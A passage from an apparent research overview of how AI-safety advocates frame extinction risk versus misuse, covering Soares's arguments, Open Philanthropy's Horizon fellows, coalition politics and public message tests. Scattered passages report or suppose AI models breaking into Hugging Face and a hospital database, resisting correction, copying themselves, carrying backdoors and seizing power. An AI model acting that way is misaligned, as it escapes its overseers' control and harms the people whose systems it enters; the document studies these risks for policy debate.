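The closest documented case is more about funding than about how advocates present the danger. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risks seriously. It paid the fellows through a little-known nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation had Horizon fellows, and so did Richard Blumenthal, who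 was drawing up a licensing plan for advanced AI.

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico, "It's all kind of hidden." David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to mask the fellows' ties. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had co-written the 2019 essay on structural risk, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy promised to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the program valued ideological diversity.

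Fortune (2023) picked up the story within days, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) then reported on several new AI policy groups, most of them linked to effective altruism. One reader commenting on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the movement's own forum, accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage, but also worried that funders were avoiding public campaigns for a pause to protect their influence with AI companies.

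This only partly bears out Soares's warning. The critics complained that the network disclosed too little about its funding, but also that it talked too much about the apocalypse. Venkatasubramanian called its concerns speculative science fiction. Yet talking about biology did not protect the network from suspicion. Bordelon treated a $10 million biosecurity grant to RAND as part of the same campaign, and cited a RAND researcher's Senate testimony on existential risk and biosecurity as an example of the network's reach. If advocates choose bioweapons in order to seem less strange, reporters may still suspect them of the same hidden agenda.

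Members of Congress seem to have been less bothered. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his office benefited from fellows with a range of experience, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its Horizon fellow full time. The episode shows that outsiders will look for a concealed motive and publish what they find, but it doesn't show that lawmakers then stop listening.

### The dinner and the endorsements

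If officials will listen to the real concern, advocates have little reason to take these risks. As evidence that they will, Soares describes a dinner in late 2024 with an elected official he doesn't name. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing they said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI would start improving itself, perhaps in as little as three years, and that the resulting superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

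The guests had wasted their chance by raising a lesser danger with an official who already feared the greater one. Soares says they told him afterwards that they were surprised, and that they have spoken more frankly at later meetings, with what seem to him good results. But this official was convinced before the meal, so the story is little evidence of how a skeptic would react to frankness. He may also have tailored his remarks to the people at the table. Soares acknowledges that people sometimes tell him politicians are just saying what their supporters want to hear, and he is not free to share the details that might settle the matter.

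His other evidence is easier to examine. Before the book came out, he and Yudkowsky asked people to endorse it, including, as he recalls, seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time, which Soares concedes might have been a polite refusal. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He doubted that AI was on course to cause human extinction, but allowed that his doubt might reflect a failure of imagination.

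The book was well received, but the five did not all endorse the same claim. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security aide, found a "compelling case" that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at Homeland Security, said that the book raised an incredibly serious issue that demanded attention, which she could have said without agreeing with its conclusion.

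Seven people is also a very small sample. Even if Soares had picked them at random from the whole profession, five out of seven would be consistent with a true rate of strong praise anywhere from about 30 to 96 percent. National security was one of the groups that responded best. Most of the celebrities who got a cold email did not reply, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but when Soares wrote, none of them would endorse it publicly. People who were only being polite would also be expected to praise it in private. Most of the officials who endorsed the book publicly had left government, so they had less to lose.

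A LessWrong moderator recommended the essay but found its argument only moderately convincing, because so much depended on how Soares had collected the blurbs. Soares replied in the comments that the endorsements would have surprised him even if he had cherry-picked them as much as possible. That is a fair answer to anyone who believes that no serious person in Washington would engage with the subject. But it does not show that frankness works better than talking about misuse, since nobody asked the same seven people to endorse an equally good book about AI and bioterrorism. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, has a larger record.

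Speaking frankly may also have become easier. A commenter who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 remembered fierce resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence). By 2025, the commenter wrote, whole government offices took the subject seriously, and advocates could be honest without being less effective. A friend of Soares who had helped draft SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, similarly said that courage that worked in 2025 might not have worked two years earlier. Shlegeris attributed the change almost entirely to AI's growing capabilities, in which case cautious advocates would have found officials more receptive too. Soares disagreed, saying that congressional staffers had received him well since the summer of 2023, and he gave blunt advocates much of the credit for the shift.

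The record is worse with the general public. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that communication centered on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilization. In mid-2025, Soares hoped that "politicians and journalists and your neighbor" might take extinction seriously by the end of the year. The following March, the podcast page for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described him as someone who kept worrying after everybody else moved on. This was not what he had hoped for, though a podcast description is weak evidence of public opinion, and this one came before that summer's break-ins.

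Leading with a concern other than extinction can also fail. Another of Soares's commenters had spent about a year at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. The commenter had expected people who joined for other reasons to come to care about extinction, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organizers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, agreed to share PauseAI's material, but it got no response. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The commenter now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does. However, copyright is very different from bioterrorism, so this is stronger evidence against recruiting people through any available grievance than against the misuse framing.

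### Remedies and deadlines

Soares thinks that substituting other worries for superintelligence leads to the wrong laws, because a legislator who fears only terrorists will be satisfied with a model that reliably refuses to help them. The company that built it can then build a more capable one. Soares grants that there "isn't zero overlap" between the issues and that advocates can build support by pointing it out. But he considers it extremely unlikely that the world will arrive at an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while discussing something else.

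Whether he is right depends on how drastic the response has to be. Advocates who want safety tests like those Amodei proposed, which could cover both dangers, can make most of their case by talking about misuse. But no plausible threat of bioterrorism would persuade governments to agree to a worldwide halt on building more capable AI, because they could require better safeguards instead. Soares and Yudkowsky's argument about remedies is therefore only as strong as their belief that nothing short of a halt will do.

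Soares also thinks that modest proposals make the warning less believable. If people really thought everyone was going to die, he asks, why would they put forward a bill that requires annual reports? One reader replied that someone who wants to end most carbon emissions can also support subsidies for solar power, and that political groups often agree on a weak measure when they can't agree on a strong one. That is a good reply as long as the advocates also say what they would ideally want.

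One argument is that advocates don't have time to work up to superintelligence through simpler and more familiar issues. Soares pointed out in 2025 that the heads of AI companies were talking about systems that would outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. He hoped they were wrong but did not know that they were. He and Yudkowsky had also spent years watching acquaintances in Washington talk about chatbots and bioterrorists, and they thought these conversations had produced nothing that would prevent superintelligence.

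But a short deadline also makes a bad first impression more harmful. Tyre describes what policy staff call "poisoning the well". Enthusiastic newcomers meet congressional staffers to propose a licensing scheme and reveal that they don't understand how Congress works. The staffers are polite, then laugh about it with their colleagues. When an established group brings a similar proposal six months later, people already associate the idea with fools. The group can wait for the staffers to forget or change jobs if superintelligence is 20 years away, but the mistake may be permanent if it is three years away.

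Fear of this makes experienced advocates wary of anyone who might embarrass them, and Tyre suspects that they press one another to say less than they believe. Each advocate who stays quiet makes the next one who speaks up look more eccentric. Tyre thought it would seem far less weird if 50 people from well-known institutions said openly that the risk of extinction was above 10 percent than if only Yudkowsky did. But whoever goes first takes most of the risk. MIRI accepts that it may be "discounted or uninvited in the short term".

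Soares uses "courage" to mean plainly naming the danger one considers most important, and he thinks one can do this politely. This is less than his critics sometimes suppose he is asking for. In a footnote he imagines an advocate who tells a senator what she believes, adds that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offers to work together in the meantime where their interests overlap. Saying this would take less than a minute of a ten-minute meeting, so she could spend the rest on bioweapons.

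## The case for combining the framings or starting elsewhere

Some advocates would open the ten-minute meeting with a chatbot's effect on a teenager, the unaccountable power that AI gives to whoever holds it, or the charge that a company has built something it cannot control, rather than with a plague or a machine takeover. There are good arguments for each of these openings, but each can lead to a law that does nothing about loss of control.

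### Starting with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to begin with harms that people already feel, because messages about jobs and children did best in their tests and messages about extinction did worst. They take extinction seriously, but they think politicians will stand up to the industry only if voters push them to, and that voters will do that only over a problem they recognize.

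Their argument relies on rules made for one harm being extended to others. In August 2025 the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Public interest in regulating AI rose sharply, and politicians took up the issue. Trippenbach and colleagues list four kinds of rules that such pressure could produce: safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency requirements with protection for whistleblowers. All four could apply to harms other than suicide. A legislature that makes companies test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs an office to set the tests, auditors to check them and a legal power to demand the results. Years later, it can use the same staff and powers to add a test for whether a model evades shutdown.

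Some of these rules would carry over better than others. An engineer could use the same whistleblower law to report a chatbot that flirts with children or a model that broke out of its test environment. Tests before public release are less useful, because they come too late for models that a company is already using internally, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. Liability may deter a careless company, but nobody can collect damages after a permanent loss of control.

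Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one durable agenda. They offer the comparison as an aid to thought, not a prediction, and acknowledge that the plan could fail. A campaign could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. Parental controls and content warnings might calm the public without giving regulators the means to deal with a worse danger. The industry could also fight back by calling the campaign a moral panic. To prevent these failures, they write, campaigners have to keep pressing after their first success and present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

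That is a lot to ask of people who may have joined over one issue. In Pennsylvania, people were angry about data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, and Governor Josh Shapiro responded with new restrictions on building them. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), these cover energy costs, jobs, transparency, the environment and local say over development. They address residents' complaints, but a data center could apparently comply with every restriction and still train a model that nobody can control.

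Trippenbach and colleagues were writing in 2025, when AI ranked low among public concerns. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) reports that it has since been rising in salience faster than any other issue. Fortune (2026) points out that there was no public backlash to build on when Geoffrey Hinton quit Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. Advocates in 2026 no longer have to create that anger, but they still have to turn it into tests and audits, and Soares would say that they may not have time.

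### Describing both dangers as unaccountable power

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo groups people and AI systems together as "misaligned coalitions" and pairs problems from misalignment with similar problems from misuse. A misaligned model might behave well for months and then switch to a different plan, and a saboteur might plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model do the same thing. In both cases, researchers have to find the rare inputs that radically change the model's behavior. Secret messages between AI systems also resemble jailbreaks, because the danger in both is an input that gets a model to do something bad.

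Ngo then compares rogue AI with concentration of power. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one serving a million people from a company's computers or one deployed throughout a major military. Human culprits also range from terrorist groups to governments. He therefore sorts threats by the size of the group behind them. He thinks that governments and engineers mostly don't need to know who is in charge of the group, and that sometimes nobody will know.

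Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups as similar: in both, humanity develops superhuman AI, which then seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it does so for a small group that controls it. They consider coups about as important as takeovers and much more neglected.

For advocates, a great advantage of warning about concentrated power is that the listener doesn't have to accept that software can have goals. A senator who thinks rogue AI is nonsense may still worry about a chief executive who commands many obedient AI agents, and many of the precautions would be the same. The theme also appeals across party lines, and three-quarters of US adults told YouGov in 2025 that they were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies. In January 2026 about 90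 people, including union representatives, religious leaders and supporters of President Trump, met in New Orleans. According to Attack of the Fanboy, the five principles in the resulting declaration include keeping AI from concentrating too much power. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further than Ngo by treating all the main harms from AI as cases of power concentration.

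The weakness of combining the framings is that some remedies work only if the holder of power is human. For example, a law requiring three officials to approve every major order to a government's most capable AI system would make it harder for a president to use the system in a coup, but it would not stop the system from acting without orders. Better alignment has the opposite problem, since it would not stop a would-be dictator. *Extreme power concentration* supposes that researchers have solved alignment and argues that AI could still produce totalitarian states more stable than any before. People in power also grow old, quarrel with their allies and depend on others to carry out their orders, while an AI system might have none of these weaknesses.

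Ngo's claim that the distinction can be ignored most of the time allows for such cases, but a campaign slogan doesn't. People who hear "unaccountable power" will probably picture a billionaire, and they may ask for higher taxes, a breakup of the company or public ownership. Public ownership would change who profits from a misaligned system without making it easier to shut down. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an overview of how AI could go badly wrong, still lists misuse, loss of control and concentration of power separately, while granting that they can overlap. Keeping them separate seems safer for anyone writing a law, even if a speech can combine them.

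### Making the company the culprit

John Sherman spent decades in television and video production before he began campaigning about the risk of extinction from AI. He wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, and he thinks ordinary people can follow the argument if it starts with what companies are doing. "We're building systems that we don't know how to control," he says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, and then asks why anyone would do that.

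This framing applies easily to the imaginary hospital break-in, whether a criminal directed the agent or it broke in while working on a contractor's billing figures. In the first case the developer failed to make the agent refuse, and in the second it failed to make the agent stay out of a locked table. Either way, a company sold an agent that broke into a hospital, and the hospital can complain before anyone knows what the agent was trying to do. Australia's government reacted in much the same way to the breach of its health statistics portal, asking whether OpenAI could face charges.

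Saying that an AI company cannot control its own product also helps with listeners who suspect that warnings about AI are a form of advertising. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who delayed regulation by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies delay it by flooding the debate with possible future risks. An advocate who marvels at how powerful AI will become can sound like part of that campaign.

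Campaigners were already using the approach in 2023, when they protested at Meta's San Francisco office. Meta had released its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download a model and remove its safeguards. One of the protesters' demands was "Take responsibility for harms caused by your AIs." In the comments under *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Ngo objected to the protesters calling Meta's existing models "unsafe". The word could mean that a chatbot says bad things or that a future model might cause a catastrophe, and he feared that years of false alarms would later count against proposals to prevent catastrophe. Another commenter, who had worked on animal welfare campaigns, replied that the public would hear only that Meta's AI work was bad. The commenter thought this was enough to create pressure, and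 that the wording didn't need to be precise until somebody drafted a law.

The hardest point to convey is that an AI system might resist correction. A misaligned system might behave well during tests, copy itself elsewhere or interfere with its own retraining, none of which a car with bad brakes can do. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on Soares and Yudkowsky's book site, quotes testimony to Congress that likened future AI models to cars or airplanes, which can be lethal "if designed badly or misused". The phrase covers both dangers, as a combined framing should, but the site cites it as an example of Anthropic playing down what it is doing. The criticism is understandable, because the comparison is likely to make people imagine a crash rather than a system that resists correction.

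Blaming the company may also imply that a more careful company would have no trouble. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The story of AI might be this* avoids this implication. Since 2022, AI companies have had every reason to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide, including lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and they have hired large numbers of researchers, yet the chatbots still do it. "This isn't just negligence," the contributor writes, because nobody has solved the problem of getting AI to do reliably what people want. Part of the reason, described in a memo from MIRI, is that automated processes "grow" modern AI systems, so engineers do not design and code them like ordinary software.

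The spillover argument also depends on this connection. An advocate can go from a teenager's death to the alignment problem in two sentences, and a parent who follows them has a reason to want more than an age limit. But the advocate still has to add that a more capable system might work against the people trying to fix it. The listener may find that as strange as ever, although by then the advocate has at least established that the developers are not fully in control.

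Naming a culprit also risks encouraging violence. On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about extinction from AI. Sherman had earlier lost a job at the Center for AI Safety after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted those words. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism have led to little violence against oil executives.

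### Allies and their price

In 2026 the safety movement argued about whether to join forces with people who worry about work, surveillance and data centers. Much of the appeal was that those people could turn out larger crowds. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that the largest AI safety protest in US history, held in San Francisco that March, drew about 200 people. Six months earlier, hundreds had come to a planning meeting about one data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than 100 of them spoke against the data center, and the meeting ran past two in the morning.

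Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argued for combining the framings because AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with other groups. He said Congress will pass something on AI regardless, and the organized groups that turn up will decide what goes into it. He called jobs, surveillance, children and data centers "symptoms" and said the underlying problem is a set of unaccountable investors and executives. Humans First is also seeking support on the right. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) calls it a conservative group, reports that it was spun out of the Center for AI Safety, and names a former Tea Party leader as its chair.

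In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht predicted in 2025 that more popular causes would capture any popular movement for AI safety. He argued that supporters rally around fixed demands, while the useful demands in AI safety keep changing with the technology. Road safety campaigners can use death counts to explain to supporters why they are moving on from seat belts to speed limits, but AI safety campaigners cannot count the takeovers that a law prevented. Leicht also feared that a movement built with donors' money would make genuine public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed the opposition to it was spontaneous. Leicht does not oppose work on near-term harms, but he would prefer many narrow groups, such as one for artists concerned about copyright, to a single movement that covers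 every issue.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 supports some of his fears. It would ban new data centers until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", share out its economic gains and stop it from raising utility bills. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* criticizes the bill for not defining "safe" or "effective". At the launch, Sanders talked at length about extinction, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity costs. A later Congress could therefore lift the ban after dealing with electricity bills and chatbots for children, and claim to have made AI safe. But the bill has too little support to be a good test of what an alliance can get into law. In September 2026 it had no Senate co-sponsors, and 14 Democrats backed the House version, according to The Jerusalem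 Post.

The allies also disagree about the facts. The most common complaint against data centers is their water use, which some safety advocates and Understanding AI's reporter think is greatly exaggerated. An advocate who joins these protests has to repeat a weak claim, correct her allies or keep quiet. Meanwhile, the labor journalist Brian Merchant said that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a July 2026 essay, warns the movement against taking up unrelated causes. In the comments, one reader wanted an alliance with the left because it already favors restraining AI. The essay's author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. People who believe that have little reason to fear losing control of it.

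PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that works mainly on present harms, marched together in London on February 28, 2026. About 300 people came. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the crowd outside Meta's offices shouting "no" when asked whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction at other stops. *One year of PauseAI UK* counts the march as a great success for coalition building, but Phil Hazelden, a programmer who went because he fears extinction, thought it felt like generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies and did not want to support it.

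Safety advocates can also find allies for a bill that already addresses their main concern. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, had won protection against digital replicas in its 2023 strike, and in 2024 it endorsed California's AI bill, SB 1047. The advocates gained the union's support without giving up their main concern, though the governor still vetoed the bill.

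## What message tests show about the public

Campaigners who argue about marches and alliances are mostly guessing at what ordinary people respond to. Researchers can test this by showing people different messages and recording which ones worry them, convince them or get them to sign something. Extinction came last in the two studies that ranked it against other harms from AI. But no study has compared messages about a person misusing AI with messages about an AI acting on its own while keeping everything else the same, so the results are only indirect evidence about which framing to choose.

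### Weapons and extinction in October 2025

Trippenbach and colleagues made the closest thing to a direct comparison, and they base their advice about jobs and children partly on it. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which of 18 short messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages of about the same length on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

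Their method was best-worst scoring, also known as maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Each respondent saw four of the messages, picked the most and the least compelling, and then did the same with another random four, for 15 questions in all. This is less tiring than putting 18 messages in order. It also stops people from giving everything top marks, as they tend to do when they rate messages one at a time. The simplest score for a message is:

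(times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

The survey asked 1,063 people 15 questions each, with four messages per question. It therefore displayed messages 63,780 times, or about 3,543 times for each of the 18 messages. If respondents picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times, it would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or about 0.17. Scores can range from −1, for a message picked as worst every time it appeared, to 1, for a message picked as best every time. A score of zero means that people picked the message as best and worst equally often.

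Because every question produces one best and one worst, the 18 scores must average roughly zero, however good or bad the messages are. Some messages would score below zero even if all 18 moved people to act, and some would score well above zero even if none did. A low score for extinction therefore means only that other messages did better.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The weapons messages came third, with what Trippenbach and colleagues call modest engagement, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to pick the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues describe it in their abstract as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result a little, since it came fourth of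 six among people aged 18 to 24. Still, an advocate choosing whether to warn about a plague or a machine takeover can fairly point out that the weapons messages did better than the existential risk messages with the same people on the same two days.

The reason is less clear. The two themes differ in the harm as well as the culprit, since extinction is much larger and more remote than an attack with a weapon. Someone can doubt that everyone will die and still accept that software might act on its own. A warning about extinction can also refer to either danger, because terrorists with AI could in principle cause it too. Trippenbach and colleagues think that worries about global security at the time probably raised the weapons messages' scores, and they note that the test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

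Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 3,543 showings, chance would usually move a score by only about 0.02 in either direction, or somewhat more because each respondent saw the same message three or four times. The wording matters more. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been zero. With only three messages to a theme, one bad line can lower the theme's ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages, though they found that the theme generally mattered more than the style.

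The tests also recorded only what respondents said would move them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore lead to less action than its score suggests.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result for extinction partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by clinging to their existing views. They also say that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story about AI rapidly improving itself feels unrealistic. They have no direct evidence that either effect is at work with AI. But if reminders of death do have this effect, a story in which terrorists kill everyone should do as badly as one in which machines do. Advocates would then gain more by leaving out the death toll than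 by leaving out autonomous AI.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults and released the results in March 2026. The lab preregistered the trial, putting its plan on record before collecting data. Participants read about harms from AI, and the lab then measured how willing they were to act. In Waging Nonviolence, the lab reports that it tested 11 arguments. AI's effect on the environment was the strongest predictor of willingness to act, job losses ranked much lower, and extinction caused by superintelligent AI came last.

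On the lab's index, the environment scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index is probably relative, since the top score is exactly 100, and the 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were ready to act. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so the trial did measure some behavior. The lab has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports campaigns against data centers, but it set its plan in advance, which is reassuring.

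The American test did not include the environment among its six themes, which may be why jobs won. Americans might well have ranked the environment high too. According to the same article, Gallup found that 71 percent of them would oppose an AI data center in their area, while 53 percent would oppose a nuclear power plant.

The trial is of limited use for choosing between misuse and autonomous AI. The arguments named in accounts of it concern the environment, jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance, relationships and extinction. None of these is about terrorists, weapons or crime, though the lab had at first planned to test AI warfare, and one of the other five arguments may have covered something similar. Surveillance is a kind of misuse, but governments and employers carry it out, and a senator worried about car bombs may favor it. The trial is good evidence that warnings about extinction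 mobilize people less than arguments about data centers do, but it provides almost no evidence that warnings about bioweapons would do any better.

Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action, ahead of fear and anxiety, which may matter for both framings. Anger at a terrorist doesn't obviously lead anyone to sign a petition about AI companies, so if anger makes people act, the result favors campaigners who blame the company. But the lab measured an association, so anger may be common among people who were going to act anyway.

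The answers also changed with the news. When Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, made headlines for making fake nude images of people, participants expressed much more anger about child safety in what they wrote. A real incident involving autonomous AI might have had a similar effect, but both the British trial and the American test came before the break-ins of summer 2026.

### Replacing the chief executives with a real incident

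The research firm Engagious happened to be testing messages while the news was coming out. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes focus groups held on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

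The script began with problems people already knew, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to possible catastrophes and finally to government measures. In July, the reason it gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, catastrophes that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

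The August participants mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but they took the danger more seriously than the July participants had. This is encouraging for advocates who want to talk about autonomous AI, and it is evidence against the idea that the association with science fiction ruins the message. The new script included an open admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, which may have made it easier for people to say so and keep listening.

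However, Engagious changed several things at once. It removed the chief executives, added the incident and the admission about science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it dehumanizes them. Two to three weeks had also passed, with more press coverage of the break-in. Part of the improvement may have come from no longer asking conservatives to trust the heads of technology companies. The summary does not give the number of participants or their dial scores, so readers cannot judge how large the "sizable persuasive effect" was.

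The result also doesn't separate the two dangers. The passage on catastrophes covered people using AI to cause mass harm, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself, so participants who became more worried could have been worried about any of these. It would be interesting to know whether a story about a system acting without being told to also made people more afraid of terrorists using AI, since the models had proved good at hacking.

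The July groups also supported all six government measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The measures would have the Department of Energy test AI systems for risks, require companies to report worrying incidents and install a "kill switch", tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and give citizens more say over data centers. If people will support a kill switch without first believing that AI might take over, advocates don't need to convince the public of that danger to get the policy, though they may still need to convince the legislators who decide what the switch has to do.

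The support had limits. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

Larger surveys also find that the public wants AI under control. Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,911 British adults in December 2025, found that people are worried about AI and want it controlled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people prefer regulation that prioritizes safety, government authority and international cooperation. But it also found that these preferences depend on how much risk people perceive, which seems to conflict with what Engagious heard. The two findings could both be true if most people already want some rules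 and the more worried ones want stricter rules. In that case, a better warning would mainly strengthen existing support for a law and make the issue more salient, rather than create new support.

### Whether one warning crowds out another

Critics of extinction warnings have long complained that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. If they are right, advocates who lead with autonomous AI make it harder for colleagues to draw attention to problems like deepfakes or biased software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines, with a little text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none.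 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

The extinction headlines had a modest effect. On a five-point scale, they raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not reliably fall. It rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. It rose less in the third, and that rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

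One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.051. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. The title is a little stronger than the results justify, but extinction warnings seem unlikely to distract individuals very much.

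Institutions may behave differently from individuals, who can take on a new worry without dropping an old one. A committee that holds three hearings on one danger, for example, may have no time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI as if it were human, points out that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

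The important question for advocates who lead with misuse is whether talk of terrorists makes people less worried about autonomous AI, as Soares fears. To test this, researchers would have to warn people about misuse and then measure their concern about autonomous AI. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate harms, but the regression results they discuss are for the extinction headlines. The immediate harms also included biased decisions and job losses, which mostly are not misuse, along with deepfakes and misinformation, which are. They did not include bioweapons.

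The tone of a message can matter even when the danger it describes stays the same. A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk. Every article explained that catastrophe could come from bad people using AI or from AI getting out of control. One was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased both people's estimate of the risk and their support for a pause in AI development. After reading it, 9 percent put existential risk at the highest of seven levels, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

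But readers found the frightening article less credible than the hopeful one, and all three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it. The student used only one article for each tone and tested many outcomes, so the findings are only suggestive. They are consistent with FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which urges communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm.

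Every article covered both dangers, so the experiment cannot show which one persuaded readers. It does show how an unfair comparison could mislead. If a plague article ended with a practical safeguard and a takeover article ended in despair, the plague article would probably raise support for regulation more, but perhaps only because of the safeguard.

### The nuclear comparison

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement placed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In an American survey, 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. Researchers then put the statement to another 1,101 Americans, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common objection, given by 36 percent of them, was that other problems mattered more. Many named nuclear war or pandemics, and many brought up climate change, which the statement had left out. Younger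 people raised this objection more often than older people (43 percent versus 28 percent).

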